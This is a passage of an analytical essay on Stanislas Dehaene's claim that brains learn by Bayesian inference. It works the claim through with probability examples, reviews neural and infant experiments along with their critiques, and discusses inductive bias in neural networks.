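# Stanislas Dehaene on learning as Bayesian inference over models of the world

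## What does Dehaene mean by saying that the brain learns like a statistician?

Stanislas Dehaene is a French cognitive neuroscientist and professor at the Collège de France who has worked on reading, arithmetic and consciousness. He argues that learning means choosing, from many possible models of the world, the one that the evidence makes most probable. He thinks the brain does this using something close to Bayes's rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new data arrive. In his account, evolution supplies the possible models and experience selects among them. He presented the argument in two lecture courses, *Le cerveau statisticien* ("the statistician brain", 2012) and *Le bébé statisticien* ("the statistician baby", 2013). A book for general readers followed in French in 2018, and Penguin Random House published the English edition, *How We Learn*, in January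 2020. Much of the mathematics comes from Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. Dehaene connects it to research on infants and on the cortex.

### Two ways to know the letter A

In *How We Learn*, Dehaene defines learning as forming an internal model of the external world. This definition includes machine learning, and he starts with LeNet, a program that Yann LeCun built to read handwritten characters and that Canada Post used for postal codes. LeNet is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. It takes in pixels and outputs a guess at the character. When the guess is wrong, training adjusts the strength of each connection in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, the guesses are good. This is pattern-fitting, which means adjusting a system's parameters until its outputs match examples, with no explicit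 hypothesis about what produced them.

Someone who has learned to read can recognise an A in typefaces she has never seen and draw one in ways that nobody has drawn it before. Dehaene takes the two abilities together as the sign of a generative model, an internal description of how observations are produced, which can be run forward to predict them. For an A, the description might be that two strokes lean together and a third crosses them, while thickness, slant and ornament vary. The reader can run this model forward to draw new As, or backward to recognise a letter by inferring which letter, drawn in which manner, would most plausibly have left the marks on the page.

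Dehaene does not deny that brains fit patterns. He thinks that the early stages of vision work much as a neural network does, within a fraction of a second, and that a slower search for rules comes on top of them. (In 2020 he thought that most neural networks lacked this second stage.)

Reasoning backward from an observation to its cause is difficult because many causes can produce the same observation. A round plate seen at an angle casts an oval image on the retina, but so would many elliptical plates. We see a round plate because that is the more likely cause. On this view, recognising anything means comparing the probabilities of the possible causes of what we observe.

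### Bayes's rule and the boxes of balls

School probability goes from causes to observations. If an urn holds three black balls and seven white ones, the chance of drawing two blacks in a row is 3/10 × 2/9, or 1/15. Bayes's rule goes the other way, from the draw to the urn:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data are seen. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(H|D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data are seen. P(D) is the average probability of the data over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. It is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

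Dehaene illustrated the prior and the likelihood in his lectures with his son's cough. Flu is the most probable cause because it is common, which gives it a high prior, and it causes coughing, which gives it a high likelihood. Lung cancer would also explain the cough well, but it has a very low prior. Gastroenteritis is common enough, but it does not make people cough.

Dehaene's main example in *How We Learn* is a set of opaque boxes full of coloured balls. When someone draws a green ball from a new box, that ball alone is little help in predicting the colour of the next one. But if every earlier box held balls of a single colour, we can infer that the next ball will also be green. Dehaene calls a general rule like "each box holds one colour" a meta-rule. Meta-rules can be learned or innate, and they narrow the hypotheses a learner considers in each new case.

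Suppose a learner is deciding between two rules about boxes of coloured balls. Under rule U, all the balls in a box are the same colour, green or red with equal chance. Under rule M, each ball is green or red with equal chance, whatever box it comes from. The learner starts by treating the rules as equally likely, then draws four balls from each of three boxes and gets four greens, four reds and four greens. Under U, each box had a one in two chance of being the colour it was, and all its balls had to match, so the likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under M, each of the twelve balls had a one in two chance of being the colour it was, so the likelihood is (1/2)¹² = 1/4096. The data are therefore 512 times as likely under U as under M, and the posterior probability of U rises from 0.5 to 512/513, about 0.998.

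Now the learner draws one green ball from a fourth box. Both rules gave that ball a chance of one half, so the odds between them stay put. The next ball is certain to be green if U is true and has an even chance if M is:

512/513 × 1 + 1/513 × 1/2 ≈ 0.999

A learner who had not seen the first three boxes, and still considered U and M equally likely, would get 0.75 after seeing the same green ball.

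Suppose instead that the second ball from the fourth box is red. That cannot happen under U, so the likelihood of U is zero. Its posterior drops to zero too, however high it was before, and the posterior of M rises to one. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is silly, because the learner must now believe that every ball is a separate coin-flip, even though the chance under M of three boxes in a row that match throughout was only 1 in 512. The fault is in the list of hypotheses, which contained nothing close to the truth.

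Dehaene's remedy is a higher-level hypothesis, W, that boxes come in two kinds, single-coloured and mixed. If the two kinds are equally common, the draws from each of the first three boxes have a likelihood of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16 = 9/32, and those from the green-then-red box have a likelihood of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Over all four boxes, the draws are about 46 times as likely under W as under M, so from equal priors W ends with a probability near 0.98. W also makes the learner more cautious. After one green ball from a new box, the probability that the next is green is now 3/4, and after two greens it is 5/6.

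The learner can also treat the share of single-coloured boxes as another unknown and estimate it from the boxes, rather than fixing it at one half. Statisticians call a model with such layers of unknowns a hierarchical Bayesian model. In his written summary of *Le cerveau statisticien*, Dehaene traces the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman and the hierarchical solution to Tenenbaum.

U did better than M in the first three boxes because it allowed so few outcomes. Every hypothesis spreads the same total probability over the outcomes it allows, so one that allows fewer outcomes gives each a higher probability. Dehaene points out that Bayes's rule therefore has Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, built in. He uses this to explain how a child could learn a word from a handful of examples. Suppose there are a hundred animals in a place, ten of them dogs, and a child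 hears "dog" three times, each time about a dog. If speakers pick their examples at random, each example had a chance of 1/10 if the word means "dog" and 1/100 if it means "animal". Three examples therefore favour the narrower meaning by a thousand to one.

### Where the hypotheses come from

I gave the learner U, M and W, but a real learner gets no such list. Dehaene proposes that learners build hypotheses in a language of thought, a set of mental symbols that combine by rules. He takes this idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. With symbols for "box", "ball", "same colour", "every" and "some", a learner can build U ("in every box, all the balls have the same colour") and, if U fails, swap one symbol to start on W. Any expression can become part of a larger one, so a finite set of symbols can produce unlimited hypotheses. Learning then resembles programming, because the learner combines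 symbols to find the shortest formula that fits the data. This preference for short formulas acts as a prior.

In *How We Learn*, Dehaene describes some evidence for the proposal from his own laboratory. People who hear *beep beep beep boop* encode it as a single formula, three identical sounds and then a different one. Monkeys register both the number of sounds and the change at the end, but their brain activity shows separate circuits for the two and no sign that they combine them.

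A learner with layered hypotheses can also learn general rules before particular ones, which Tenenbaum calls the blessing of abstraction. In the example of the boxes, the learner is nearly sure of the rule after twelve balls but knows nothing about the colour of the fourth box. This is because every ball drawn gives evidence about the rule, whichever box it came from, but the learner needs a ball from the fourth box to learn its colour.

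Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum found the same order in a 2011 simulation that Dehaene presented in his lectures. Their program had to learn which events cause which, and also the abstract principle that some variables depend on others. It learned the principle first, which then helped it find the particular causes much faster. Dehaene concluded that the idea of causality need not be innate. That seems right, but the program's language could already express the principle before any data came in, and learning the principle first helps only learners who can formulate it.

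### Predictions down, errors up

Dehaene favours a proposal called predictive coding to explain how the cortex might do this. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to the sensory areas, which compare them with the signals from the eyes and ears. The difference, called the prediction error, travels back up and corrects the model.

The link with Bayes's rule is easiest to see for a single quantity. Suppose the brain expects an object 10 centimetres away and the eyes report 14. If both the expectation and the report carry bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes's rule reduces to

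new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

where K is the variance of the expectation divided by the sum of the two variances. The bracket is the prediction error. With equal variances K is 1/2 and the estimate moves to 12. If the variance of the expectation is three times that of the report, K is 3/4 and the estimate moves to 13. A circuit that passes errors upward and weights them by reliability can therefore carry out Bayesian inference with no formula written anywhere in it.

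There is good evidence that the brain generates error signals. A new sound after a run of identical ones evokes a characteristic wave on the scalp. Neural fatigue could explain this, since the cells that respond to the old sound have been firing repeatedly and those that respond to the new one have not. But, as Dehaene notes, the wave also appears when two sounds have been alternating and one of them suddenly repeats, where fatigue would predict a weaker response. The brain even responds to silence when an expected sound fails to arrive. These results show that the cortex predicts sounds, but not whether it weighs hypotheses by their probability, because a circuit that had only stored which sound usually follows which would also react to the repeat and the silence. Dehaene himself is guarded about the most detailed version of the theory, Karl Friston's, which he says has not been definitively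 validated.

Tianming Yang and Michael Shadlen came closer to showing the brain doing Bayesian arithmetic in a 2007 experiment that Dehaene also reports. They showed monkeys four shapes, one after another, each of which changed the odds that a reward lay behind a red target rather than a green one. Neurons in the parietal cortex fired at rates that followed the running sum of the evidence, measured in logarithms. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so this is Bayesian updating in single neurons. But the problem had only two fixed answers, and the monkeys, who had practised it for thousands of trials, did not have to invent a hypothesis.

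### The ferret recordings

A more ambitious test examined whether the visual cortex contains a whole model of the visual world, including its prior. The test assumes that each momentary pattern of firing is one guess about the scene, and that more probable guesses occur more often. The review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* explains that in the dark, with no data, the posterior equals the prior, so spontaneous activity should reflect the prior. If the model fits the world, the posteriors for all the scenes an animal meets, weighted by how often it meets them, also average out to the prior: Σ P(H|D) P(D) = P(H). Activity in the dark should therefore have the same distribution as activity pooled across many natural scenes.

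Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011) tested this in awake ferrets of different ages in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model of the environment*. Spontaneous and evoked activity grew more alike as the animals developed. The similarity was specific to natural scenes, since block noise and drifting gratings, which ferrets don't see in the wild, evoked patterns less like the spontaneous ones.

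Michael Okun, Kenneth Harris and others objected in 2012 that the match might be trivial. Neurons in a patch of cortex tend to become active and quiet together, and if these swings are similar in darkness and in light, the firing patterns will look similar too. Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues, a group that includes the original team, tested the objection on their own data in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013). They built artificial spontaneous activity that kept each neuron's firing rate and the swings of the whole group but was otherwise random. In adult ferrets, this artificial activity matched the film-evoked activity significantly worse than the real spontaneous activity did, so the swings alone cannot explain the result.

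Okun, Yger and Harris (2013), in a response under the same title, accepted that point and made a stronger argument. They had simulated a network with random connections that learned nothing, and it showed the same pattern. Its real spontaneous activity was closer to its input-driven activity (45 bits per second, on a measure of the distance between distributions) than a randomised version was (74). The two kinds of activity resemble each other simply because the same wiring shapes both. Fiser and colleagues answered that nobody had shown that such a network's spontaneous activity matches its response to natural scenes better than its responses to noise and gratings, as it did in the ferrets' cortex. I think this is their best point. They also agreed that the match by itself does not show learning, and said that they had never claimed it did. In ferrets whose eyelids stayed sutured until the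 experiment, the two kinds of activity still converged with age, and visual experience made a clear difference only in the oldest group.

Later evidence is mixed. Avitan, Pujic and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development*, imaged the tectum, the main visual centre of a fish's brain, in zebrafish larvae from 4 to 15 days old. Spontaneous and evoked patterns became less alike with age, and they concluded that their results do not support the idea of a prior. The comparison with the ferret study is limited because they studied the tectum rather than the cortex and used plain spots as stimuli. However, spots of that size resemble the larvae's prey, and they recorded far more cells than the ferret study's 16 neurons. In ferrets, Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues, in *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*,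 found that responses at eye-opening are variable and unlike spontaneous activity, and that visual experience then aligns the two. That favours the earlier ferret result and gives learning a larger part in it. But their model explains the change by the alignment of incoming signals with existing circuits, without needing probabilities.

### Is it the best way to learn?

Dehaene also writes in *How We Learn* that one can prove the Bayesian approach to be "the best way to learn", a claim that no brain recording could settle. The proof he gave in his 2012 lectures is the Cox–Jaynes theorem. It assumes that degrees of plausibility are represented by real numbers, that different routes to a conclusion agree, that all available data are used, and that equal states of knowledge get equal plausibilities. Only the rules of probability, including Bayes's rule, satisfy these requirements, up to a change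 of scale.

This theorem is about consistency, and a consistent learner can still be wrong. If U starts at one in a million in the boxes example, the same twelve balls and the same correct arithmetic raise it only to about 0.0005, and a green ball from the fourth box is almost no evidence about the next. A further result shows that a Bayesian learner does at least as well on average as any other, but that average weights each possible world by its prior probability. Neither result determines which prior to hold or which hypotheses to consider, so "best" means best for a given prior and a given set of hypotheses. The learner who trusted M after the mixed box broke no rule of probability. Dehaene would presumably reply that evolution has tuned our priors and hypotheses to the world we live in. That may be true, but it is a biological claim that the theorem does not support.

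The second difficulty is the amount of computation required. To find P(D), the learner must add up the likelihoods of every hypothesis. *How We Learn* mentions a proposal that about fifty yes-or-no settings describe the grammars of the world's languages, which makes over a million billion possible grammars. At a billion grammars a second, a single exact update would take thirteen days, and a language of thought has no upper limit on its formulas. Algorithms can often avoid checking every hypothesis, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general networks of variables is NP-hard, which means that no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP. Brains must therefore approximate. Dehaene accepts that the brain may run only an imperfect Bayesian algorithm, but the proof of optimality covers only the exact calculation, so an approximation needs separate justification.

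Critics have raised a related objection to the evidence. Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that the updating rule explains little by itself. They said a model's explanation comes mainly from its hypotheses and priors, which modellers often choose without measuring the environment or considering how a mind would compute the answer. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modellers can present almost any behaviour as optimal if they may adjust the prior, the likelihood and the penalty for errors after seeing the results. They added that simpler non-Bayesian models usually predict the data about as well.

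Dehaene's response to awkward evidence shows why the charge has some force. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people make systematic errors with probabilities. Dehaene suggests that the errors may come from the decision rather than the estimate of probability, that the brain may approximate, that conscious verbal reasoning may be worse at this than unconscious perception, or that the wording of the problem may mislead. Each explanation could be true, but together they could explain away almost any error. The last explanation has had some testing, however. Tevye Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that people fail when a problem gives them the wrong picture of what causes what. When they changed one sentence to give a better picture, people's judgements improved.

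Bayesian researchers replying to their critics put less weight on optimality than Dehaene does. In 2011, Nick Chater and colleagues replied to Jones and Love that the fundamentalists they were attacking did not exist, since Bayesian researchers already study algorithms and environments and compare rival models. In 2012, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that they had misread what Bayesian models are for and had offered no specific alternative to compare them with. They treat Bayes's rule as a framework for building models, each of which can fail. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not support the claim that brains learn in the best possible way.

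A better answer to the just-so charge is an experiment in which the modeller has nothing left to adjust. Dehaene cites one that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks ran in 2002, in which people judged the size of an object by sight, by touch, or by both. Given the reliability of each sense alone, the theory predicts that the combined judgement will be an average weighted by reliability, and that its own reliability will be the sum of the two. People's judgements matched closely. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the prior over formulas in a language of thought, because the modeller chooses the symbols and so decides which formulas count as short. The charge is much harder to answer for the language of thought than for perception, and Dehaene locates what is distinctive about human learning in the language of thought.

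## Do babies reason with probabilities?

If evolution supplies the machinery for weighing hypotheses, babies should have it before anyone teaches them to count or speak. In *Le sens des probabilités chez l’enfant*, one of his lectures on the "baby statistician", Dehaene (2013) proposed that very early in life, a child represents probabilities, updates them by Bayes's rule at several levels of abstraction, weighs a vast range of hypotheses at once and compares the resulting predictions with what happens. In his written summary of the course, he suggested that these abilities may be present from birth. He also admitted that the hypothesis was still speculative.

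### Piaget's counters

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who founded much of the study of child development, had reached the opposite conclusion with Bärbel Inhelder in 1951. They lined up eight red and eight white beads at one end of a tray, then tipped it back and forth so that the beads gradually mixed. Four- and five-year-olds expected the beads to return to their places. In another task, children drew counters from a bag while looking at a copy of its contents: six red, four blue and one white. A child of five years and eight months predicted white because there was only one. Piaget concluded that the idea of chance appears between about seven and eleven and matures around twelve. He thought children must master reversible mental operations before they can see that shuffling is not reversible.

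Dehaene objects that Piaget relied on what children could say or draw, although their gaze, surprise and spontaneous choices might reveal knowledge they cannot put into words. He adds that Piaget reported anecdotes without statistics and seldom used tasks with exact mathematical predictions. These criticisms are fair, but the child with the counters still gave a wrong answer with the contents in plain view. A child's gaze can show that she expects something without showing that she can reason with that expectation.

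Most of that evidence comes from the looking-time method, in which researchers infer what infants expected from how long they look at an outcome. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke did much to establish the method. The more unexpected an event is, the longer infants watch it, according to a Medical Xpress (2011) report on her work and Tenenbaum's.

### Four red balls and a white one

Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia used this method with eight-month-olds in 2008, and Dehaene (2013) made their experiments central to his case in *L'apprentissage bayésien*. An experimenter closed her eyes and took five balls from a covered box, four of one colour and one of the other. She then uncovered the box, which held 70 balls of one colour and 5 of the other. The babies looked longer when the box did not fit the sample. In the reverse test, they saw the box first and looked longer at a sample that did not fit it.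 When the experimenter took the balls from her pocket instead, the babies showed no preference, so they were not just reacting to a mismatch of colours.

The evidence in the sample is overwhelming. If each draw is independent, a red ball is 14 times as likely to come from the mostly red box as from the mostly white one, and a white ball is 14 times less likely. Four reds and a white therefore favour the mostly red box by

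14⁴ / 14 = 14³ = 2,744 to 1

If we account for the balls not being put back in the box, the ratio rises to about 13,100 to 1. A Bayesian who began with even odds would be practically certain, but so would a baby who followed the simple rule that a handful taken from a box looks like the box. The pocket control does not exclude this rule, because the rule applies only to balls from the box. The experiment also did not test whether babies use priors, since neither kind of box was more common than the other.

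Xu's later work makes a crude matching rule less plausible. With Stephanie Denison, she showed 11-month-olds that velcro held the red balls in place. These infants looked longer when a red ball came out, whatever the share of red balls in the box, so they took account of which balls could move. Denison, Reed and Xu (2013), in *The Emergence of Probabilistic Reasoning in Very Young Infants*, then tested younger babies using less lopsided boxes, with four balls of one colour for every one of the other. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 64 to 1. Six-month-olds distinguished likely from unlikely samples, but babies of four and a half months did not. The younger babies may have failed because of poor attention, for example, but these results don't support an ability present from birth.

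### A lottery for one-year-olds

A baby who has watched many draws could learn which outcomes are common without any idea of probability. Téglás, Girotto and colleagues (2007), in *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months*, ruled this out by showing infants events they had never seen before. Three identical objects and one different one bounced around a container for 13 seconds. A screen then hid the container, and one object came out of a pipe at the bottom. Twenty 12-month-olds looked for an average of 12.6 seconds when the different object came out, and 9.3 seconds when one of the three identical objects did.

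To check whether infants had looked longer at the odd object just because it was more interesting, the experimenters put a barrier in the container that trapped the three identical objects. Another 20 infants looked longer when one of the three came out (14.3 seconds against 12.1), although these were the less interesting objects. This was a good control, but the samples were small, and the researchers had to exclude 20 other infants from the main experiment, mostly for fussiness.

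The same team showed older children films of a ball in a box with one hole on one side and three on the other. The children pressed a button as soon as the ball came out. At first, both three- and five-year-olds reacted more slowly when it came out of the single hole. For half of the children, the ball then came out of the single hole in 18 films out of 24. The five-year-olds in this group gradually began to react faster when it came out of that hole, but the three-year-olds did not.

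Dehaene takes this as a sign of how deeply rooted the sense of probability is, but the result fits poorly with Bayesian learning. Eighteen exits out of 24 are 3¹², or about 530,000, times as likely if the single hole has a three in four chance as if it has a one in four chance. Even a learner who gave the higher figure a prior of one in a thousand should have come to favour it. The three-year-olds could change their expectations when told what to expect. After an experimenter told a separate group that a special ball usually left by the single hole, they reacted faster on that side. Reaction times are noisy and may have hidden some learning from the films, but the experiment is better evidence that young children have expectations than that they revise them by Bayes's rule.

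In *Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference*, Téglás, Vul and colleagues (2011) studied the lottery again, using a precise model. They varied which objects were near the exit when the screen came down and how long it stayed down, from almost no time to two seconds. After a very short wait, infants looked longer if a distant object came out, whichever kind it was. After two seconds, they looked longer if the rare kind came out, wherever it had been. After one second, both the object's position and the number of each kind affected how long they looked.

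This is what an observer should expect if the objects move at random, since a nearby object will probably leave first, but starting distance matters less as the objects mix. The researchers simulated many random paths, with objects that moved continuously and could not pass through walls. From these they calculated P, the probability that an object of the observed kind would be the one to leave at that moment. They defined surprise as 1 − P, which matched the looking times well.

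Babies would show a similar pattern if they followed two simple rules, expecting the nearest object after a short wait and the most common kind after a long one. The best reply from the model's defenders is that it also fits several earlier experiments on how infants track objects behind screens, without further assumptions, as Dehaene reports. The two rules cannot do that. But the researchers already knew those results when they fitted the model, so the fits are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

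### One guess or a thousand

Dehaene acknowledges that it is hard to believe a baby simulates thousands of paths in two seconds, but he notes that the predictions barely change if each baby runs only one, two or four simulations.

The looking times are averages over many babies, so they cannot distinguish babies who represent a probability from babies who each make one guess. Suppose there are three yellow objects and one blue, and the wait is long enough for position not to matter. If each baby imagines a single outcome, three quarters of them will imagine yellow and one quarter blue. Three quarters will then be wrong if blue comes out, and one quarter if yellow does. The average surprise is 0.75 for blue and 0.25 for yellow, exactly as if every baby had calculated 1 − P, where P is the probability of the outcome.

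Brian Leahy and Susan Carey argued in 2020 that children under about four often make one guess and treat it as fact. In one task they discuss, an experimenter hides one sticker in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups. The single cup is the only one sure to hold a sticker, but three-year-olds choose it just 60 per cent of the time or so. This would be expected if they picture the second sticker in a particular cup of the pair and then see two equally good choices.

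Bayesians have a good answer to part of this. Edward Vul and colleagues showed in *One and Done?* (2014) that when thinking takes time, it can be best to act on very few samples from the posterior. A baby who makes one guess could therefore be doing something sensible and approximately Bayesian, provided that guesses come up in proportion to their posterior probabilities. But Dehaene's hypothesis is that each baby represents whole distributions and weighs many hypotheses at once, and a baby could make one guess without doing either.

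### Which toys squeak?

Experiments on how infants act provide stronger evidence. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested infants of 13 to 18 months with a box of blue and yellow balls. The experimenter took out some blue balls and squeezed them to make them squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

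Three blue balls from a mostly blue box are unremarkable. From a mostly yellow box they suggest that she is choosing blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, n the number she draws and α the prior probability that she picks only from the balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, the chance of n blue ones is βⁿ, whether or not she is being selective. If only the blue ones squeak, it is 1 when she is selective and βⁿ when she is not. The likelihood ratio in favour of "all squeak" is therefore

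L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

When α is one half, L is 0.59 for three blue balls from a box that is three quarters blue. For a box that is one quarter blue, L is 0.03 for three blue balls and 0.40 for one blue ball.

| What the infant saw | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue balls from the mostly blue box | 0.59 | 80% |
| Three from the mostly yellow box | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
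| Two from the mostly yellow box | 0.12 | 47% |
| One from the mostly yellow box | 0.40 | 82% |
| Three that fell out when she shook the mostly yellow box | 1.00 | 76% |

In the most informative condition, the experimenter shook the balls out of the box, so she could not have chosen them. The infants saw the same three balls come from the same mostly yellow box, but more than twice as many tried the yellow ball as when she had reached in. A rule about colours alone would not predict this difference. Repetition did not explain the results either, because infants who saw one blue ball squeezed six times still tried the yellow one 82 per cent of the time.

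Across eight conditions, L correlated at 0.97 with the average number of squeezes. That figure slightly overstates how well the model fits, since each condition had only about 16 infants, and the share who squeezed at all was no higher for the shaken box than for conditions with a much lower L. Gweon and colleagues also note that the data fit almost as well if infants simply assume that people choose on purpose unless there is evidence otherwise. Even so, the infants used how the sample was drawn to decide what it meant, which takes much more than comparing the sample with the box's contents.

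In 2011, Gweon and Schulz found similar flexibility in 16-month-olds. When a toy failed, infants tended to seek another person's help if the evidence suggested that their own handling was the cause, and to try another toy if it suggested that the toy was at fault.

### Learning a word from three examples

The same reasoning about samples could explain how children learn words so quickly. *Vers une théorie bayésienne du lexique mental* (Dehaene, 2013) presents Xu and Tenenbaum's model, in which each hypothesis about a word is a set of things it could name. If the set has N members and a speaker picks examples from it at random, the likelihood of n examples is (1/N)ⁿ. This is the rule that favoured "dog" over "animal" by a thousand to one.

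The power n explains why a second and third example can change a child's mind. Suppose a child knows of ten dogs, two of them Dalmatians, and initially thinks a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian favours the narrow meaning by only 5 to 1, so "dog" stays ahead by 4 to 1. If the word meant "dog", three examples would rarely all be Dalmatians, so seeing three Dalmatians favours the narrow meaning by 125 to 1 and puts "Dalmatian" ahead by about 6 to 1.

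Xu and Tenenbaum found this shift in adults and in three- and four-year-olds, who are much older than the babies in the box experiments. In a related experiment, preschoolers narrowed the meaning only when they had reason to think the speaker had chosen the examples to fit the word.

John Spencer and colleagues challenged the result in 2011. They found that adults stopped narrowing the meaning when the three examples appeared one after another rather than together, which should not change the likelihood. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank replied in 2018 with 12 experiments on 600 adults. They reproduced both sets of findings and traced the disagreement to the order of the trials rather than the timing of the examples. The effect seems real, but it depends on details of the task that the formula leaves out.

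Children also learn general rules about words, much like the meta-rules in Dehaene's boxes. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for objects grouped by shape. The children then extended new names to objects of the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and over the next two months they learned more object names than untrained children. Dehaene treats this as hierarchical inference, while Smith and colleagues attribute it to children learning to attend to shape when they hear a name. Both accounts predict faster learning, so the result does not favour the Bayesian one.

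### Apes, adults and large numbers

*Experiencing statistical information improves children’s and adults’ inferences* notes that great apes, and even some birds, pass comparable tests of statistical inference. This fits Dehaene's view that animal brains also approximate Bayesian inference. But it means that success on these tests cannot be evidence for a language of thought, which he considers distinctively human. Some animals may succeed by simpler means. *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* reports that the monkeys could use shortcuts but failed to infer samples from populations, so passing a test is weak evidence of statistical inference unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

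If babies are good statisticians, it is strange that adults, who have had years more practice, often neglect base rates, the background frequencies that should supply their priors. One explanation is that babies see the balls, while adults in most experiments read percentages. *Experiencing statistical information* supports this explanation, since both children and adults made better inferences when they experienced the statistics than when they received a description. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, associative system that is prone to error and a slow, verbal one that can reason. On that view, babies would have only the fast system, so Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti (2012), in *The Probable and the Possible at 12 Months*, take infants' success as evidence against the division.

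The comparison is not clear-cut, because the babies had no base rate to neglect. A fair test would make one kind of box much more common than the other and use a weaker sample. The sample must be weaker because, with evidence of 2,744 to 1, babies would nearly always reach the same answer whether or not they used the prior.

The number of objects also matters, even when the probabilities stay the same. Téglás, Ibanez-Lillo and colleagues (2015), in *Numerical representations and intuitions of probabilities at 12 months*, found that infants looked longer at the unlikely outcome when there were few enough objects to track individually, but not when there were more objects in the same ratio. Xu and Garcia's younger babies succeeded with 75 balls, but they were comparing a sample of five with a whole box, not predicting a single object. Babies may use one method for small sets of possibilities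 and another for proportions. Researchers still disagree about this, and the 2026 review *理解不确定性* ("understanding uncertainty") presents numerical and logical accounts as rivals.

### How well do the findings hold up?

Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed in 2012 that infants were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising, and kept watching those in between. If so, longer looking does not always mean greater surprise, and looking time cannot simply rise with 1 − P. But their measure of surprise was Bayesian, so their result counts more against a simple reading of looking times than against the idea that babies track probabilities.

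Ezgi Kayhan and colleagues found another departure in 2017. When one sample was only nine times as likely as the other, babies looked longer at the likely one (Medical Xpress, 2017). A longer look at either sample shows that babies can tell the two apart, but if researchers count both results as success, they need to say beforehand which one they expect.

Téglás and Bonatti (2016), in *Infants anticipate probabilistic but not deterministic outcomes*, point out that surprise after an event does not show that the baby predicted it. They therefore examined where infants looked before the outcome, and found that infants anticipated it when it was uncertain. This partly answers the objection, but infants did not anticipate outcomes that were certain, which should be the easiest to predict.

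Attempts to repeat the main findings have had mixed results. In an eye-tracking experiment, infants aged 8 to 11 months saw a ball drawn from a container where none, half or all of the balls were its colour. Their total looking time did not depend on how likely the ball was, although a finer analysis of their gaze found a difference. By contrast, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024) found the usual preference for an improbable ball when the experimenter had looked unsurprised before revealing it. When she had looked surprised, the preference disappeared or reversed, as if the infants had treated her expression as evidence about the ball.

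Denison and Xu reported in 2014 that 12-month-olds who preferred pink lollipops, for example, would crawl to a cup holding a hidden lollipop from the jar with the higher proportion of pink ones. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* (2020) is the most direct challenge to this finding. It used a similar task with 12-month-olds and with three- and four-year-olds, and no age group chose by proportion. The infants also failed when one cup was certain to hold what they wanted, so the task itself may have been too hard for them. The preschoolers' failure is harder to dismiss because it matched earlier findings at that age.

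## How much knowledge does Dehaene think is innate, and must it be?

To reason with probabilities, babies need hypotheses to reason about. Dehaene argues in *How We Learn* that evolution supplies many of them, including expectations about objects, number and space. He supports this with a sound general argument, that every learner needs assumptions, and with experiments on babies and young animals, which are harder to interpret.

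### Why every learner needs assumptions

Suppose a child wants to know which blocks switch on a machine. Each block is red or green, large or small, and round or square, so there are eight kinds of block and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds work. After trying five kinds, she can exclude all but 2³ = 8 rules. Each untried kind works under four of those rules and fails under the other four, so if she gave all 256 rules the same prior, each untried kind still has a 50% chance of working as far as she can tell. Rule M in the boxes example had the same defect, since it made every sequence of colours equally likely.

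To learn anything about new cases, she has to favour some rules, such as those that mention only one feature, over others. Machine learning researchers call this an inductive bias, which means anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another.

Dehaene's main example is the convolutional network, a type of neural network that includes LeNet. It applies the same small filter, which might respond to an edge, at every position in the image. This builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere, and whatever the filter learns in one place works everywhere else. In the first layer of the 1998 version of LeNet, 122,304 connections share 156 adjustable numbers. Without this sharing, training would have to set each connection separately.

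His other example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its designers had built in the layout and symmetries of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position produces eight equivalent versions, so the symmetries made the search eight times smaller. Dehaene adds that assumptions speed up learning only if they are correct. A program that treated mirror images as equivalent would learn Go faster but have trouble telling *b* from *d*.

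Even correct assumptions may be unnecessary. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, did not use the symmetries and still won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that an image network without convolution did worse than convolutional ones after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million, so more data made up for a weaker assumption. A learner needs some inductive bias, but not necessarily any particular one.

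### What 750 megabytes can build

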